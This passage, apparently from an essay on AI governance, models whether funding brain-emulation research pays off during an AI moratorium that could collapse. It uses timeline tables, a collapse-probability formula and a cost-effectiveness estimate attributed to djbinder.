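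The table compares those periods with the time emulation might need. It uses the earlier model, in which 30% of the brain research can't be sped up. For a halt that starts now, it assumes today's AI doubles the speed of the other 70%. For a halt just before AGI, it assumes better AI makes that 70% five times faster, starting one year from now if AGI is seven years away, or two years from now if it is 14 years away. All these inputs are illustrative.

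| Emulation at today's pace | Halt starts now | Halt just before AGI, due in 7 years | Halt just before AGI, due in 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 years (Schons, optimistic) | 14 years | 3 years | None needed |
| 38 years (Sandberg's median) | 25 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 99 years (neuroscientists' median) | 64 years | 37 years | 31 years |

A two-year pause is too short in every case except the one that needs no pause. These are the times needed to finish an emulation before the pause ends, and they include no time for the emulated people to do safety research.

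A later halt can be much shorter, because brain researchers get better AI first. But it is more dangerous, because nobody knows exactly when AI will reach human level, and a government that waited for the last safe moment could easily miss it. Scher and colleagues similarly set their training limits low because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous. Their halt would therefore look more like the second column, though narrow scientific AI could keep improving and shorten the wait.

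A short pause could be more useful after AGI, if AGI had already done enough of the research for emulation to be about a year away. djbinder thinks this is the best case for funding emulation now. In this scenario, governments would recognise the danger and stop AI from advancing further, but they might not be able to keep the moratorium in place until an emulation was ready.

### A moratorium that could collapse

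Suppose the moratorium has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months from when it begins. The chance that the moratorium lasts long enough is:

P = e^(−hT)

If earlier research lets the project finish Δ months sooner, this chance rises by approximately:

Gain = hΔ × e^(−hT)

The gain is small if the moratorium is very fragile, because it will probably collapse long before the emulation is ready. It is also small if the moratorium is very stable, because then the emulation will probably arrive in time anyway. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium's expected life equals the time emulation takes. djbinder assumes that emulation takes 12 months, and that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months:

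Largest gain = Δ / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = about 0.9%

In this best case, the chance of having an emulation in time rises from about 37% to 38%. The table shows how the results depend on the moratorium's expected duration.

| Expected life of the moratorium | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner | Chance it lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points | Almost zero |
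| 1 year | 37% | 0.9 points | Under 0.01% |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.8 points | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points | 14% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 points | 61% |

Making the moratorium more stable helps far more than saving nine days. If diplomats could extend its expected duration from one year to two, the chance of success would rise by 24 percentage points. That might be much harder than funding a laboratory, but it would also give everyone working on AI safety more time, including those with no use for emulation.

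djbinder then estimates what the $100 million is worth. The chance of a world where emulations are useful and governments agree to a moratorium is put at 1%, and having emulations in time is assumed to reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points in that world. Since the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the best expected life, djbinder uses a gain of 0.3% instead of 0.9%:

0.3% × 1% × 10 points = 0.0003 points

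That is a reduction of three in a million. On these figures, djbinder thinks $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion wouldn't be. Someone who put the chance of that world at 10% would get a result ten times larger.

The most questionable input is the 0.3 months saved. A mouse emulation that could learn might save four months instead, if researchers had one before AGI. With an expected life of one year, the chance of success would then rise from 37% to 51%.

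The constant risk of collapse is also a simplification. MIRI's draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before it leaves. If countries kept to that, a 12-month project that started when the treaty took effect would finish even if one of them gave notice the next day. But a long moratorium might become more fragile as chips spread and researchers found cheaper ways to train AI. A country could also cheat without giving notice.

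If emulation takes ten years instead of one, saving 0.3 months adds at most 0.09 percentage points, a tenth as much as before. The moratorium must also be much more stable. A moratorium expected to last two years has a 61% chance of outlasting a one-year project but less than a 1% chance of outlasting a ten-year one.

However, earlier research can also save more time on a longer project. The largest possible gain in the chance of success depends on the share of the work saved, so it is the same for saving three months out of ten years as for saving 0.3 months out of one year. If the moratorium had an expected life of ten years, a crash programme that cut the work from ten years to five would raise the chance of success from 37% to 61%. Large early investments in emulation therefore make more sense for people who expect the work to be slow and the moratorium to be fairly stable.

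djbinder's 12 months also assumes that AGI exists and can do most of the research. MIRI wants to stop before that point. If governments halted AI now and emulation took the 25 years in the table for Sandberg's forecast, a halt with an expected life of 20 years would have about a 29% chance of lasting long enough. For an even chance, its expected life would have to be about 36 years.
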